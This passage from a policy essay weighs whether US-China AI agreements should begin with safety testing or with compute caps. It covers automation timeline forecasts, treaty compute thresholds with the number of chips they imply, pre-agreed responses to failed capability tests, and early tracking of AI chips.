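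Others expect much more time. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, about seven years after even the slowest schedule would finish. But he also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029, which is high enough to make a slow sequence hard to defend. In a letter that Burnham read to the committee, Britain's AI Security Institute said it was highly uncertain how far AI would go in building its successors.

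A late limit could still be useful, since automating research wouldn't instantly cause a disaster. Governments can also move quickly after a shock. McGuire notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement and the partial test ban within nine months of the Cuban Missile Crisis. They had been discussing a test ban since 1958, though, so much of the preparation was already done. Early testing might similarly help governments prepare for limits on AI, provided that officials drafted thresholds and limits at the same time instead of waiting for years of results.

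### Limits first, or both at once

People who favor starting with limits doubt that tests can give enough warning. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a critical amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines training caps with monitoring, and lets an international body pause a run if it sees worrying capabilities. Under this agreement, governments wouldn't need proof of danger before restraining development.

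The caps can be so low that monitoring the small projects they cover would be a huge task. *Article IV*, from a related draft treaty, lets developers do training runs below 10^22 operations without oversight. Larger runs need approval, and those above 10^24 need a special exemption. With the Nvidia H100 chips from the earlier compute-cap example, a 90-day run of 10^24 operations would take about 320 chips, and one of 10^22 would take about three.

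Starting with limits wouldn't necessarily be faster either. Plan A's monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop, so governments that acted sooner would have to rely on trust or on cruder checks, such as counting chips, and accept a greater risk that someone was cheating.

Tests would serve a different purpose if governments set limits first. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a cap on training compute that rises once the parties have met a certain condition. If that condition were a safety test, a clean result would loosen the limit, whereas in the testing-first sequence a dangerous result tightens it. Governments that began with limits would be safer while they waited, but they would have to decide when to loosen those limits based on clean results, which are weaker evidence than dangerous ones.

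Kokotajlo now prefers that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. This plan would partly meet the Chinese broadcaster's other demand, that Washington prove its rules work on American companies before asking China to restrict releases. Opponents would answer that an American slowdown gives China time to catch up, whatever its effect on Chinese research. Adopting the plan would take an American government much less worried about its lead than the present one.

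The two governments could also introduce testing and limits together by agreeing before the first test how they would respond if a model failed. They might choose one narrow danger, such as helping novices make pathogens, and promise to delay any model that poses it until safeguards work. Each would find this easier to accept before it knew whose model would fail, because afterwards the country with the failing model would have a strong reason to dispute the threshold. The promise would be a small burden if no model failed, and it wouldn't restrict general capability. Beijing might still see the rule as aimed mainly at Chinese open-weight models, and the governments would have to resolve that concern before testing began.

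Work on broader limits could start with tracking all AI chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that doing this soon would make a secret data centre much less likely later and preserve the option of stronger agreements. There is a good argument for starting early even if testing comes first, because inspectors may never find chips that disappeared before records began, whereas testers who miss a published model this year can download it next year.
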